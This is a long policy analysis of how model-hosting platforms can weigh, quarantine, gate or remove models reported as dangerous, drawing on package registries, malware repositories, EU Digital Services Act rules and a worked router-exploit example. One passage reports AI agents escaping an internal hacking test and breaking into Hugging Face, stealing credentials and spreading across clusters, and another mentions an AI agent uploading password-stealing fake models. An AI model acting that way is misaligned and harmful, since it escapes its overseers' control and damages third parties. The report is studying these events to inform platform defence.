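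At the end of April 2021, GitHub published a draft rule on exploits and malware and invited comments until 1 June (*A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, 2021). Its chief security officer said the draft separated actively harmful content from research code "at rest", but security researchers were unhappy with it, according to SecurityWeek. In the final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use code, which can serve both attack and defence, and assumes that people who post it mean well. GitHub also included an appeals process in the rule and suggested that project owners list a contact so that people could resolve disputes with them directly.

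Under the current rule, GitHub restricts dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub to deliver the code in an ongoing attack. It usually starts by requiring people to log in to see the code, and disables or removes it only as a last resort. GitHub tries to contact the owner, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and doesn't aim to purge every copy from the site.

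The rule sets a higher bar than GitHub's explanation in 2021. GitHub said then that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but it didn't say they were getting the code from Jang's page. Even so, the rule might not have kept the page up, because Jang had posted the code as a gist, a simple way to share a snippet. GitHub gives gists as an example of content that it can't put behind a login and may have to remove.

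GitHub treats npm, the JavaScript package registry it owns, more strictly because it considers npm a place for installing and running code, not for research. This makes sense because developers' tools install packages automatically, so a malicious package can harm people who never chose to study it. A model hosting platform serves both people who download a model to examine it and people whose software loads it without anyone reading the model card.

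### How package registries act on a report

PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, is a useful example for a host with little money. It has one full-time safety employee, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the *Python Developer Tooling Handbook*.

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a suspicious project except delete it, which was nearly impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative they began using that August. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installation programs read, and its owner can't change it. An administrator can later restore or delete it.

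By the end of 2024, PyPI's administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had deliberately made the code hard to read, which broke the site's rules, and fixed it after the administrators wrote to them. The single restoration suggests that the administrators rarely quarantined harmless projects, although some owners of harmless ones may have given up without objecting.

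Anyone logged in to PyPI can report malware using a button on the project's page. The login requirement helps PyPI track reports and prevent abuse (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Trusted reporters have a separate channel, which PyPI (2024) built so that their software could submit reports directly. Under a draft plan, a project would be automatically quarantined after two reports from trusted reporters, or one from a trusted reporter and one from anyone else. Further reports from ordinary users would not count, so they couldn't get a project quarantined by themselves.

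PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days (*PyPI in 2025*). In 2026, attackers added password-stealing malware to two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timing:

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
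| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total time available | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Reports from trusted reporters triggered the Telnyx quarantine automatically, but it took longer after the first report than the LiteLLM quarantine did. An automatic system has to wait for several reports, so it probably helps most when no administrator is awake. The LiteLLM quarantine still came too late for many users, who had already downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI therefore also advises people to set their installers to ignore anything published in the last few days.

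According to npm, people who report malware must give their name, email address, the affected versions and a description of what the malware does. npm's security team then confirms the report, removes the package, puts a placeholder under the same name and publishes a warning. An example on npm shows that the placeholder is a nearly empty package with a note that the original contained malicious code, so anyone who installs the package by its old name gets something harmless.

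These instructions give no response times, though npm has far more malware than PyPI. npm accounted for 90% of the more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages that the security company ReversingLabs counted in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The number found on PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891 over the year, which could mean attackers uploaded less malware or researchers detected a smaller share of it.

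### How many false alarms a registry can bear

A registry could scan every upload instead of waiting for reports. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna et al., 2025) reports that PyPI tried this in 2020 and stopped two years later because of too many false alarms. In interviews with researchers, administrators said that wrongly flagging even 0.01% of harmless packages would be too much. Users published 3.9 million files on PyPI in 2025. If each file had a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, the administrators would have about 390 a year to check, or roughly one a day.

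Newer detectors still miss that target. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 packages over 37 days. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day.

*MalGuard* (2025) describes a test of another detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The detector flagged 144 packages, of which 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads that used some of the same functions as malware, and six were pranks. The false alarm rate was about 0.05%, five times the rate the administrators had called too high.

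But a person can check two false alarms a day in a few minutes, so these detectors might still be practical. Automatic tests for dangerous capabilities would be much harder to manage. If new uploads to Hugging Face resemble the existing collection, about 400 of the 3,000 repositories added each day hold text-generation models. A test with the 5% false alarm rate assumed in the earlier examples would wrongly flag about 20 of them, and each would take far longer to check than a short Python program. A host with one reviewer should therefore run capability tests only on models that have drawn a specific complaint.

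### Who may download live malware

Antivirus companies and researchers need real malware to study, and several collections provide it on different terms. VirusTotal checks each uploaded file with many antivirus scanners. It lets "qualified customers" and antivirus partners find and download harmful samples, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. It offers premium features under separate terms, based on a customer's "demonstrated need to defeat malware". VirusTotal's *Terms of Service* (2021) allowed people to use samples only to detect and prevent malware, and warned uploaders that partners would receive their files immediately.

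MalwareBazaar is far more open. It holds over 1.1 million confirmed samples, which anyone can download for free, though commercial users may have to pay. MalwareBazaar's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the site limits downloads to 2,000 a day per IP address because bandwidth is expensive, so the limit isn't a safety measure. VirusShare is between the two. People have to ask for an invitation, and the site can withdraw their access at any time.

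MalwareBazaar and VirusShare both distribute samples in password-protected archives and publish the password. This prevents someone from running malware by mistake, but it doesn't keep out attackers.

Giving away malware is easier to justify than giving away a dangerous model. Once antivirus companies have a sample, they can update their products to block it, which makes it less useful to attackers. Studying a model's ability to write exploits doesn't reduce that ability. Researchers may learn which flaws to fix first, but the next user can ask the model about other flaws. If a host wants to give researchers access to a model it has withdrawn from the public, VirusTotal and VirusShare are better examples to follow than MalwareBazaar.

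MalwareBazaar also notes that by March 2020, only a third of the files on VirusTotal had set off at least one scanner, and concludes that the rest appear to be benign. That conclusion is too generous, because new malware can get past every scanner.

### Scanning models for malicious code

Hugging Face's scanners include the antivirus program ClamAV, a scanner from Protect AI, and Picklescan, which checks files in the pickle format. These files can run code when someone loads the model. In early 2025, researchers found two malicious models that none of the three scanners had flagged. Picklescan apparently hadn't recognised the file as a pickle, according to heise's *Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*.

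Scanners missed other malicious uploads in 2026. In March, halaali198 (2026) found a fake language model that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded it. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Each scanner had either reported no issue or not yet run. In November, an AI agent published fake models that stole passwords and keys. One of them had no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

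A high download count doesn't show that a repository is safe. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool, uploaded in May 2026 with a nearly identical model card and a program that installed password-stealing malware. It became the top trending repository and had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that someone had inflated the count.

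*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five held models in GGUF, a format commonly used on home computers. In the larger of the two campaigns behind them, the attacker uploaded the files days before activating the attack.

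A host that scans models only when they are first uploaded can miss an attack like this one, so it should scan again whenever a file changes. PyPI goes further and rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents attackers from poisoning a version that people already trust. A model host could adopt the same rule and ask uploaders to publish later changes as a new version.

The scan looked for particular attacks in one file format, so the site may have had more than five malicious models. Protect AI had scanned more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%, according to The Next Web (2026). But a suspicious file may be harmless, so these figures probably overstate the amount of malware.

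Neither count comes with a false alarm rate, and published rates for scans of model files are scarce. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports no false alarms and 24 malicious chat templates (small programs that format a conversation for the model). The false alarm figure comes from the scanner's developer, so a host should test the scanner on files from its own platform before relying on it.

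People raise false alarms too. One Hugging Face user reported a 44-byte file as *Illegal or restricted content*. The uploader replied that the file demonstrated a bug in software that reads model files, and pointed to the explanation in the repository. The user apologised and admitted they hadn't checked it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan by 29 November. That day, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that another platform was still offering a file with the same hash as a file in one of those repositories, and that the file's page showed 173 downloads. The platform could have found the file if somebody had sent it the hash.

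### Where models differ from malware

An analyst can often settle a claim about malware by running the file on an isolated machine and watching what it does. If it sends the user's passwords to a stranger, it is malware. Some malware waits for a date or a command, so a clean run proves little, just as a low test score proves little about a model. But a model's ability comes in degrees, so two reviewers might agree that it builds a working exploit in 12% of attempts and still disagree about whether to call it dangerous. A host assessing such claims shouldn't expect to match PyPI's four hours.

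Dangerous models are also harder to recognise than malware. Attackers can make many versions of the same malware with different hashes, and MalwareBazaar asks people to submit only one from each campaign. Antivirus companies recognise these versions by the code or behaviour they share. There is no agreed way to tell from a model's weights whether it can write exploits. Retraining changes a model's hashes but may leave that ability intact. The methods for tracing lineage can show that an upload is related to a known model, but not that it is dangerous.

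VirusTotal can compare the results of many scanners from different companies. A host that gives a model several quizzes gets much less independent confirmation, because the quizzes share blind spots.

Malware and dangerous models also harm different people. Malware usually harms the person who downloads it, so a warning puts most people off. Someone who wants a model for attacking others might take the same warning as a recommendation. If a host announced that it had removed a model because it could write working ransomware, some readers would look for a copy, and a published hash would help them confirm they had found it. npm's public warnings are therefore a poor example to follow when a model has dangerous capabilities. The host should give the uploader the full reason for the removal and tell the public only which rule the model broke.

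Exploit code resembles an uploaded model more closely than malware does, because it does nothing until someone uses it and can help defenders as well as attackers. An exploit loses most of its value once people install the fix, so GitHub can reasonably expect to lift a restriction on it eventually. But a capable model may find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so restricting it becomes pointless mainly when equally capable models are freely available elsewhere.

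### What a model host can borrow

Quarantine suits model hosting because the host can use it before deciding whether a model is dangerous. The host hides the model, keeps the files and prevents the uploader from changing them during the review. A malware report usually takes hours to resolve, but a complaint about a model's capabilities could take weeks, and a quarantine that long would penalize an uploader whose model is harmless. The host therefore has to be more careful than PyPI about how long a quarantine lasts. It should set an end date at the start and quarantine a model only when the complaint is specific and credible.

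PyPI's draft rule for combining reports could help a host decide which complaints are credible. But the host shouldn't copy a malware registry's list of trusted reporters, because someone who is good at spotting password stealers may know nothing about biology. The host should also check what depends on a model before hiding it, because new users can't use an adapter if they can't download its base model. PyPI accepted a similar problem when it chose to quarantine whole projects, which also blocks people who want an older, safe version. A model host could avoid some of this disruption by quarantining only the disputed version.

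Shared records would save small hosts a lot of work. PyPI publishes a project's quarantined status so that installers and mirror sites can act on it. For dangerous capabilities, hosts would do better to exchange records privately, for the reasons given above. A record should contain each file's hash, the parent model, the tests and their results, and the rule that the host applied. A bare verdict of "dangerous" would be less useful because other hosts may have different rules, and it could spread one host's mistake to every site that used the record. VirusTotal lets users flag false positives, and hosts that share records would need a similar way to correct errors.

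Model hosts can use tiered access as malware repositories do, letting researchers download a model that the host has withdrawn from the public. The serious limitation is that a researcher could leak the weights. Malware repositories run the same risk, but a leaked sample is less of a problem once antivirus products can recognise it.

Parts of the registries' approach don't work for models. PyPI's advice to wait a few days before installing a new package works because someone usually finds the malware in that time. Nobody learns what a new model can do in that time unless someone tests it. A host might also remove an upload automatically when a scanner finds known malware, but it shouldn't do this when a model fails a capability test, because these tests are wrong too often.

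GitHub's rule about active attacks is the hardest for a model host to apply. The rule protects useful research, and a model host could also presume that uploaders mean well. But GitHub may be able to see an attack fetching code from its servers, while a model host sees only that someone downloaded some weights. The host would have to rely on outside evidence, such as a report from an investigator who found the model on an attacker's machine.

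George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models stripped of their refusals were "certainly problematic". Under GitHub's rule, nearly every one of these models would stay up until someone connected it to an attack. Waiting may be acceptable for a model that can exploit only old flaws, since people can install the fixes. It would be reckless for a credible claim about biological weapons, because the first confirmed misuse could kill many people.

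## Weighing the errors and choosing a measure

A host rarely knows for certain whether a model is dangerous, even after reading the claim, tracing the parent model, running tests and hearing from the uploader. It has to act on a probability, which depends partly on the share of reported models that are dangerous.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 10,000 models have drawn complaints and 1 in 100 adds real danger, meaning it lets an attacker do substantially more than they could already. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models. The table shows the results if it also wrongly flags 10% or 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published real ones.

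| | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless models flagged (of 9,900) | 990 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 7.5% | 45% |

With the first test, more than nine alarms in ten are false, because harmless models are far more common than dangerous ones. Even if the test caught all 100 dangerous models, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 7.5% to about 9%. A host that wants to trust its alarms should work on reducing false ones, for example by comparing each model with its parent and counting refusals separately.

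The chance that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on who reported it. If 1 in 5 models reported by a specialist research group is dangerous, one that the first test flags has a 67% chance of being dangerous. A host can keep a record of which complainants have been right, but the record will have gaps because the host seldom learns when it has cleared a dangerous model.

Figures on what applications are for don't provide a base rate for dangerous models, because a malicious application can run on a weak model. For example, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models without safeguards, and classifies 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model also did the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy.

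### When removal is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of removing a harmless model, and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one up. Leaving the model up has an expected cost of p × M, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 20 times F, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A host that thinks missing a dangerous model is much worse than removing a harmless one should act on fairly weak evidence.

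This assumes that removal prevents all the harm. If the parent model and other copies remain available, removal may prevent only a share of it, s, and the threshold becomes:

p > F ÷ (F + s × M)

With M still 20 times F and s at one tenth, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%.

Both formulas also leave out any loss from removing a model that really is dangerous. The ability to write exploits, for example, may make a model useful to defenders as well as attackers. If honest users lose F whether or not the model is dangerous, removal is worthwhile only when p × s × M is greater than F.

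| Who bears the cost of removal | Removal prevents all the harm | Removal prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users lose only if the model is harmless | 4.8% | 33% |
| Honest users lose either way | 5% | 50% |

A flagged model with a 7.5% chance of being dangerous is over the threshold in the first column and well under it in the second. With the better test, a flagged model has a 45% chance of being dangerous, which is over the threshold in three of the four cases. A host could spend days improving its tests and still decide badly if it hasn't considered what removing the model would achieve.

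Nobody can measure F and M precisely, since lost research and successful attacks have no common unit. The host can instead try a range of ratios of M to F. If removal prevents a tenth of the harm, the 33% threshold rises to 67% when M is 5 times F and falls to 9% when M is 100 times F. If the host would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it doesn't need a more precise estimate of the ratio.

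For biological weapons, where M could be enormous, the host's initial estimate that a complaint is right should depend on how specific the complaint is. If M is 10,000 times F and removal prevents a tenth of the harm, the threshold for removal is about 0.1%. In the first example, which assumes that 1 in 100 complaints is right, a model that passes the test still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the host made that assumption for every biological complaint, it would have to remove every reported model, even those that passed, and anyone could get a rival's model taken down by claiming it might cause a pandemic. The host should start far below 1% for a one-line complaint about a model that writes poetry. When a biological complaint is specific and credible, the low threshold is a good reason to restrict the model straight away and ask an expert.

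### What a wrong removal costs

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what defenders could lose. AI agents broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused to help, so the company turned to GLM-5.2.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, which set off the commercial providers' safeguards. By running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the team finished in hours what would usually take days and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

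*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, as saying that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but the incident does support it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

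OpenAI later reported that the attackers were its own models, mainly an unreleased research model, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. They did not need a public model, so removing every dangerous model from Hugging Face would not have prevented the attack. Removing GLM-5.2 would also have slowed the response.

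But GLM-5.2 was a developer's original release, not a derivative altered to remove refusals. If the host had removed one such derivative of GLM-5.2 and left the original up, the security team would have lost nothing. The harm from a wrong removal therefore depends on what else honest users can get. It is greatest when the removed model does something useful that no other available model does.

Removing a model can also break the software of people who have never heard of the complaint, if that software needs to download the model. Suspending the uploader's account does far more damage. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a user suspended under Hugging Face's policy can lose access to everything they host, and the policy sets no notice period. 10a Labs found 364 compressed copies of uncensored models on the account of a student who had uploaded more than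 26,000 models. Suspending that account would take down about 70 other models for every one the host objected to.

### What a wrong refusal to remove costs

The host can restore a wrongly removed model the same day, but it can't recall a dangerous one from the people who have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights can spread quickly and irreversibly.

The first few days matter most because the host can't undo any download made during the review, while an uploader whose harmless model is unavailable for a week usually loses only that week. The case for removal weakens later, because once many people have copies, removal can no longer prevent most of the damage it could have prevented earlier.

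Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this risk as minimal if a model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, but notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison. A host can make a rough comparison by checking whether the parent model, a search engine or an existing tool already offers the same help.

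The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that successive releases may substantially raise the total risk even if each one looks acceptable. Comparing each upload with its parent doesn't fully prevent this, because someone can make a chain of fine-tunes that each add a little risk. The host should therefore occasionally compare the latest model in such a chain with the first.

### Whether removal works

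Banning models can lead users to copy them to another host, as happened on a large scale with Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that recreate real people, most of which users had made to imitate female celebrities. It gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord and copied models to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred them in batches.

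404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the resulting copies had bland names such as "Test model", so nobody could tell from their pages what they did. The archivists ran a separate website that matched the original names and file hashes to the new addresses. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and the reporter used it to find the copies.

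Such cases don't clearly show that removal is pointless, though people often cite them as proof. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models, so the 5,000 or so copies amount to a tenth at most. Other copies may have existed elsewhere, and the archivists were still working. Even so, someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the copies, so the ban did make the models harder to get, though probably not for the people who wanted them most.

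Civitai's advance notice helped the archivists. A host that fears the same response should restrict the model without warning and explain why at the same time. If Civitai had also privately sent Hugging Face its list of hashes, a simple comparison could have found every unchanged copy, even if it had been renamed.

People also routinely copy models when nobody has threatened a ban. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored language models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". A host that removes only the repository named in a complaint will often leave two or more copies of the model on its site. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a host can find many of them by checking a few accounts.

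### Ready-made copies or home-made ones

People who oppose removing stripped models often argue that anyone can make one, and the evidence partly supports them. 10a Labs found that people uploaded about 89 original uncensored models per month before an automated tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. If a host removes a stripped copy of a popular model, somebody can replace it with little effort.

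The other side argues that most people will use a model only if somebody else has prepared it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that 11,598 uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Automated systems account for some of these, and one person can download a model many times. Still, there were about a thousand makers and many millions of downloads, which suggests that few users make their own.

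10a Labs' study of applications supports this. The number of new applications built on uncensored models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people install and run a model with one command. Of the applications' instructions, 43% mentioned Ollama and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available, though this evidence doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth.

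Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it easy to remove a model's refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the resulting models. Taking such a model down probably does little against a skilled attacker, who can make a replacement. It may stop someone without those skills who would have used a ready-made copy, as long as another copy isn't easy to find.

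Removing a stripped copy of a widely available model usually achieves little and does little harm to honest users. More testing won't change that, so the host should decide whether its rules allow such copies and treat them all alike. Removal can achieve much more when an uploader has added an ability using training data that others don't have, and few people have downloaded the result. The host should spend most of its time on these models.

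If every host judges each copy of a model by what its removal would achieve, each can truthfully say that removing its own copy would change little while others stay up, so nobody removes anything. A host can partly avoid this problem by judging all the copies on its site together and by privately telling other hosts what it has found.

### Measures short of removal

A host has options between removing a model and doing nothing. For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face lists making them less visible, asking the uploader to turn on gating or make them private, and disabling access. Its content policy also lists asking for changes, attaching a label and restricting the user's interactions.

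| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Warns people who open the page | Stops nobody from downloading |
| Delisting | Keeps the model out of searches and recommendations | Anyone with the address can still get it |
| Gating | Makes users identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval | An approved user can pass the files on |
| Switching off hosted inference | Stops people from running the model on the host's machines | The weights are still available |
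| Quarantine | Blocks new downloads during a review | Penalises the uploader before a decision |
| Removal | Blocks new downloads permanently | Existing copies survive |
| Referral to a government institute | May get an expert test | Takes time and restricts nothing by itself |

Labels require few resources, but few models carry them and visitors can easily ignore them. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label opens a warning that visitors can dismiss with a click or turn off in their settings. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that only 16.5% of the uncensored models it covers have this label. Hugging Face designed the label for violent and sexual content, so it doesn't indicate that a model can write exploits. A more useful label would name the parent model and link to its published evaluations. This would help a company avoid installing a model it didn't want, but it might also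 help someone looking for a dangerous one.

Delisting suits a model that the host finds distasteful but not dangerous. Software that already depends on the model keeps working, and researchers can still get it from a direct link.

How well gating works depends on who approves access. On Hugging Face, users may have to accept a licence and give their contact details to the repository's owner, according to Gorwa and Veale. This makes the licence more likely to bind users, but an uploader who wants to help criminals will approve their requests. When the complaint is about the uploader's intentions, the host or an independent organisation should decide who gets access. In its 2024 submission to the US government, Hugging Face described a version in which an independent organisation grants access for specific, well-justified research projects.

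With hosted inference, the model runs on the host's machines and users only send requests. The host can switch it off at once, and users don't keep a copy. The effect of hosting on access depends on the model's size. An ordinary laptop can already run a compressed model with 8 billion weights, but few people can run GLM-5.3 at home, so hosting it would let many more people use it.

Hosts also have more responsibility for tools they run themselves. After AI Forensics published its tests of image-editing Spaces, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face what it was doing to stop the tools from undressing people in images. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she cited a report that the company considered it technically impossible to filter requests or check outputs across the whole platform, and asked whether it had tried. A host can switch off a single tool after a complaint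 without filtering the whole platform.

Quarantine suits the period of investigation, as it does at the package registries, and should cover any copies on the same site.

A host should refer a complaint to specialists when it can't safely test the claim itself, as with nearly every serious biological complaint. Institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have these specialists, but they may not take the case or answer quickly. The host still has to decide whether to restrict the model in the meantime.

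A middle option that burdens honest users far less than removal but prevents much of the same harm always raises the chance of danger needed to justify removal. Suppose, with invented figures, that gating burdens honest users a tenth as much as removal and prevents half as much harm, and that the other numbers are as before, with removal preventing a tenth of the harm. Gating is then better than doing nothing once the chance of danger passes about 9%. Removal is better than gating only above about 47%, though it beats doing nothing above 33%.

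### Reasons, appeals and abusive complaints

In the EU, the Digital Services Act limits how a host can use these measures, even when it is enforcing its own terms. Article 14 requires hosts to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights, so deleting an uploader's whole account over one ambiguous model would be hard to defend. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

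Article 17 requires a host to give the uploader a statement of reasons, no later than when the restriction starts. Small hosts have to do this too. The duty covers delisting and temporary blocks as well as removal, so a quarantine needs its own statement. The statement has to include:

- what the host has restricted, where and for how long
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a complaint
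- any use of automated tools
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the model breaches it
- how the uploader can challenge the decision.

The host should name the complainant only if strictly necessary. Larger platforms must also send their statements to a public database, so they should describe evidence about a dangerous capability in general terms. For example, a platform could write that the model built working exploits in 14 of 50 attempts, which gives the uploader a specific claim to dispute without publishing an exploit.

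Clear reasons also make unequal treatment easier to spot. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that could imitate Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political uses, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the removal request, and said only after press coverage that the rightsholder had sent it. The unexplained removal in October 2026 raised the same doubts.

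Hugging Face has handled other cases better. In a discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member told a Space's owner that its gallery contained forbidden material. The owner could still open and edit the Space, and staff offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the material or added safeguards. A host could make a similar offer to an uploader whose model is harmless but whose page advertises break-ins.

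Platforms above the EU's limit for small companies, broadly 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, also need a free appeals process that stays open for at least six months. Complainants can use it too if the platform refuses to act. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be purely automatic. Either side can then go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the fees if it loses. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.

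Appeals succeed often enough to be worth offering even where the law doesn't require them. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal against bad ones. Outside bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but this figure is also hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that one such body has decided many cases in the user's favour simply because the platform didn't send it the disputed content. A model host should therefore keep the files, the saved page and the test results until every deadline for an appeal has passed. If it deletes a model and its evidence together, it can't defend its decision or restore the model.

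Some complainants will try to use the process against rivals. Under Article 23, larger platforms must warn people who often send obviously unfounded notices, and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. The platform has to consider how many unfounded notices a person sent, what share of their notices these were, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. A small host can write the same rule into its terms, but should apply it only to complaints that were plainly baseless when they arrived, because an honest researcher may be wrong about something as uncertain as a model's abilities.

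Article 18 of the Act also requires a host of any size to tell the police or courts promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A model's high score on a biology test probably wouldn't count, but a message from the uploader about a planned attack would, and the host should report it before doing any more tests.

### One request from arrival to decision

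One hypothetical host is an Irish company with twelve employees and one graphics processor. Its terms ban models designed for break-ins and allow it to restrict any model that substantially adds to what attackers can already do.

On 1 May, an employee of a security company reports RouterWren-8B, a fine-tune with 8 billion weights. The employee says that it writes working exploits for home routers and that ordinary models of its size can't. The report includes a name and the exact address, and the employee privately sends a recording of a successful test. This claim about capability is specific enough to check. The reviewer saves the model's page, which describes the model as a tool for testing router security and doesn't offer it for break-ins.

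A scan finds no malicious code. The reviewer finds two compressed copies on another account, and the three repositories have 212 downloads in total. Because the complaint is credible and the model is only nine days old, the host quarantines all three until 15 May. It sends both account holders its reasons the same day.

The uploader left the parent field blank. A comparison of the weights gives a probability of 0.97 for one well-known base model, and no other candidate scores above 0.41. The reviewer records the base model as the probable parent. Nobody has published an exploit-writing test of that model, so the host has to run its own tests.

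The reviewer next gives both models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The fine-tune correctly answers 70 that the parent gets wrong, and the parent correctly answers 60 that the fine-tune gets wrong. If coin tosses decided which model got each of these 130 questions right, the split would be at least this uneven more than 40% of the time, so the quiz shows no clear gain. The quiz could also easily have missed a practical skill.

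The complainant has supplied five simulated routers, each with a different known flaw, for testing the specific claim safely. The reviewer checks the setup, disconnects it from every other network and gives each model ten attempts per router. With a limit of 15 minutes per attempt, this takes about a day. The fine-tune succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts and the parent in one. Neither model refuses, so refusals can't explain the difference. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand tests. But the complainant chose the flaws, perhaps because the fine-tune does well on them.

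The uploader replies on 9 May, under her real name. She runs a small security consultancy and lists the public articles about router flaws that she trained the model on. The fine-tune predicts text from these articles much better than the parent model does, which supports her account. The articles explain how to exploit three of the five flaws, and nine of the 14 successes were on those three. An attacker could have found the same help with those three flaws by using a search engine.

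The other five successes are more worrying because they came from 20 attempts on flaws that her articles don't cover, and the parent failed all 20 of its attempts on those flaws. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so it is only moderate evidence that the training taught the model something more general.

The reviewer now has to turn this into a probability. She starts at 10%, because the complaint was detailed, and judges that the test results are about six times as likely if the model is dangerous. This raises the probability to 40%. She thinks the uploader's open and partly verified account is half as likely if the model is dangerous, which lowers it to 25%. These are her judgements, and a colleague might reasonably have ended at 15% or 40%.

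She again sets M at 20 times F. Few people have the model and she has found no copies on other sites, so she estimates that removing all three repositories would prevent half the harm. The threshold for removal is then about 9%, and doing nothing is hard to justify. She estimates that gating, with the host approving each user, would prevent 40% of the harm at a fifth of the cost to honest users. The expected benefit, after subtracting the expected cost, is:

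removal: 0.25 × 0.5 × 20F − 0.75 × F = 1.75F

gating: 0.25 × 0.4 × 20F − 0.75 × 0.2F = 1.85F

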